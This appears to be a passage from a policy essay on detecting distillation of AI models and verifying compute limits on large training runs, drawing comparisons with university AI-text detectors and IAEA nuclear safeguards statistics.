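None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (*China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to its own strength in science and technology (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)).

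In its reply, the commerce ministry argues both that the companies did nothing of the kind and that there is nothing wrong with it. Students accused of using AI sometimes make the same two arguments. The second argument challenges the rule itself. Some AI experts also made it when the White House accused Moonshot in July, saying that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so training on it isn't theft. But a company can break a seller's terms of use without stealing anything.

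That July accusation concerned a finished model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new model in 15 days would be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

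Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5. It is a weaker answer to the agencies' September claim that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data, because a developer can add such data in the last stages of training, which take much less time than the main run.

OpenAI was also slow to reach a conclusion. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September the company accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). K3's quality alone had not settled the question, just as an essay's quality doesn't show who wrote it.

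### Mistakes about distillation

The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the copying less useful. The Next Web objects that each false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers without knowing it. Suppose a company has ten million accounts, 25,000 of them run by distillers, and its monitoring catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags one ordinary account in 1,000. The company would alter its answers to 22,500 distillers' accounts and about 10,000 ordinary ones.

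Students at Washington State University couldn't see the detector report about their own essays. A customer in this position wouldn't even know they had been accused. Closing an account is harsher, but the customer would at least know to complain. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that don't make the service worse for legitimate customers. If they work, they would avoid the problem.

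Wrongly accusing a whole company could do far more harm. A bill that Representative Bill Huizenga drafted in April 2026 would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist (Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026)). A distiller now mostly risks losing accounts it can replace, and it gains a faster and cheaper way to build a strong model, so the incentives favour copying. Sanctions would change that, but they would also make each wrong attribution much more damaging, which is a reason to require evidence that someone other than a competitor has checked.

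A watermark could supply some of that evidence. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues trained models on text with a watermark in its choice of words. They could detect traces of the watermark in the new models even when only 5% of the training text carried it, with a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The companies that would have to add such a watermark want to catch distillers, which gives them a better reason to add it than helping lecturers does.

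A match would show only that the company's text was in the training data. Chatbot text is all over the internet, and a developer that collects web pages will pick some up without querying the model that wrote it. The strength of the trace might help separate a few stray pages from a deliberate campaign, but someone would have to set a threshold, and lawful developers close to it would risk being wrongly flagged.

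### Chips, electricity and large training runs

A very large training run is much harder to hide than an essay or a batch of chatbot requests. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The law sets no limit on size, but people who want one usually propose a threshold of this kind. An H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a big training run might achieve 40% of that. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need

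10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

Including the rest of the servers and the cooling, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts. Together the chips draw 45 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 37,000 American homes. Newer chips are more efficient, but a run of this size still requires a large building, a big power supply and an order that only a few manufacturers could fill.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
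|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | How much computing power a buyer could have | Where the chips are now, and what they do |
| Electricity and satellite images | That a large data centre exists and is running | Whether it trains models or serves users |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | What the customer ran on them |
| Inspections | Whether the declared work matches the machines | Anything at a site nobody has declared |

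No single source of evidence is enough, because training a model and answering its users' questions use the same chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten possible methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspected country. Satellites need none, inspections need its permission, and some methods require changes to the chips.

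Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspections might fill the gap. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots on a sample of chips came from runs the developer had declared. Governments would also track chip sales so nobody could build up a large stock unnoticed.

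Sampling makes this practical. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who examines 230 chips at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 (1 − 0.99²³⁰), as long as the records on the chips are genuine. One positive result exposes the whole run, whereas a university that questions a random tenth of a class learns only about the students it questions.

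*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers still have to build many of the tools or test them against a determined opponent. They also warn that such monitoring needs safeguards against abuse.

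Export controls on AI chips show how hard it is to measure violations without inspections. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with 140,000 as a middle figure. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers that inspectors could count, yet the highest plausible estimate is more than ten times the lowest.

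When officials do look, a false accusation of reselling chips is fairly easy to correct, because the buyer can show them the chips. Likewise, in several student cases decided by invented references, the accused could answer by producing the source. A government accused of hiding a training run may find it harder to respond, because opening a data centre to foreign inspectors could reveal commercial or military secrets, and refusing would look like guilt.

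### Targets for nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with these problems for over half a century, and they decided in advance how often they were willing to be wrong. Under safeguards agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, as 8 kilograms. The IAEA treats a 90% chance of detecting a diversion as high and a 20% chance as low, and it usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

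The inspectors compare the amount of material that should be in a plant with the amount they measure, and investigate if too much seems to be missing. Let σ be the typical measurement error. To keep false alarms at 5%, they ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.64σ. To have a 90% chance of exceeding that level, a diversion must be at least

(1.64 + 1.28) × σ ≈ 2.9σ

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% at plants of this type, so σ is 80 kilograms. With a yearly balance alone, inspectors could reliably detect a diversion only if it exceeded 230 kilograms, enough for 29 bombs by the IAEA's measure. They therefore also rely on cameras, seals and much more frequent measurements. Setting a detection target didn't make the measurements accurate, but it let the agency see exactly where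 they fell short. Few universities did an equivalent calculation for their students' essays before they started using an AI detector.

The IAEA can tolerate a 5% false alarm rate, far higher than the 1% that Vanderbilt found unacceptable, because inspectors respond to an alarm by measuring again and asking the operator for an explanation. Only the agency's board can find that a country has broken its agreement. Washington State and Australian Catholic University also told staff to treat flags as a reason to investigate further, but staff often referred cases with the flag as the only evidence.

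Repeated inspections also help. If monthly inspections each have only a 20% chance of detecting a continuing diversion, and the chances are independent, there is a 93% chance of detecting it within a year (1 − 0.8¹²). But false alarms add up too. If each inspection has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a plant that diverts nothing has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, which would be intolerable if every alarm led to a penalty.

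The IAEA's worst failure was in Iraq, where inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that the country had run a secret programme to enrich uranium, much of it at undeclared sites. Accurate measurements at declared sites could not detect the work done elsewhere. In 1997 the agency drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it. A treaty on training runs would also be weak against undeclared sites, just as a school's filter covers only the devices the school knows about.

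### Where the comparison with schools holds

The three kinds of rule differ from one another and from a ban on AI in essays, which affects how far the experience of universities applies to each.

| | Take-home essay | Origin of a model | Distillation | Very large training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be watched | Every student | Contractors and all their suppliers | Millions of accounts | Perhaps a few dozen companies |
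| Trace | Wording | Behaviour, paperwork | Seller's records | Chips, buildings, electricity |
| Can someone check again? | Rarely | Yes, while the model is in use | Yes, while the accounts are open | Yes, for months |
| Does forbidden work look allowed? | Often | Often | One request at a time, yes | Partly, since serving users needs the same chips |

The case in the last column has the least in common with the essay. The obstacles to enforcing a limit on very large training runs are that the tools are unfinished and that governments may refuse inspection. Neither has much to do with a classifier's error rate, so Turnitin's troubles don't show that such a limit is unenforceable.

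The comparison with universities holds best for rules about a model's origin once the model has passed through several hands, and for attempts to prove distillation from a finished model. In both cases, copying is easy and the result looks like lawful work. Universities got more reliable answers when they checked at a point where somebody could observe the work. The equivalent for AI models is to ask contractors for records when they buy a model, and to look for distillation in the seller's logs.

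A missed violation can also do more harm here than at a university. A university can tolerate a detector that misses some AI text because one undetected essay does limited damage, but an open-weight model that escapes a safety rule can spread in unlimited copies. The House chairs cite a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, that according to an American developer can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. If the danger is that great, a regulator should accept more false alarms than a university does, and then has to keep the burden of each one small for the innocent, as the IAEA tries to do.

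Those who might evade rules on powerful AI models are also more capable than students, who disguise AI text with a tool that costs a few dollars. An AI company or a government has experts, money and a strong reason to get ahead of its rivals. In that respect, universities' experience may be too encouraging.

Even physical evidence, such as the number of chips used in training, may become less useful. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a capability that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 1,400 in three years. A rule that applies above a fixed number of training calculations would still cover the largest training runs, but it would miss some developers with that capability. Officials would then have to judge more of the finished models by how they behave.
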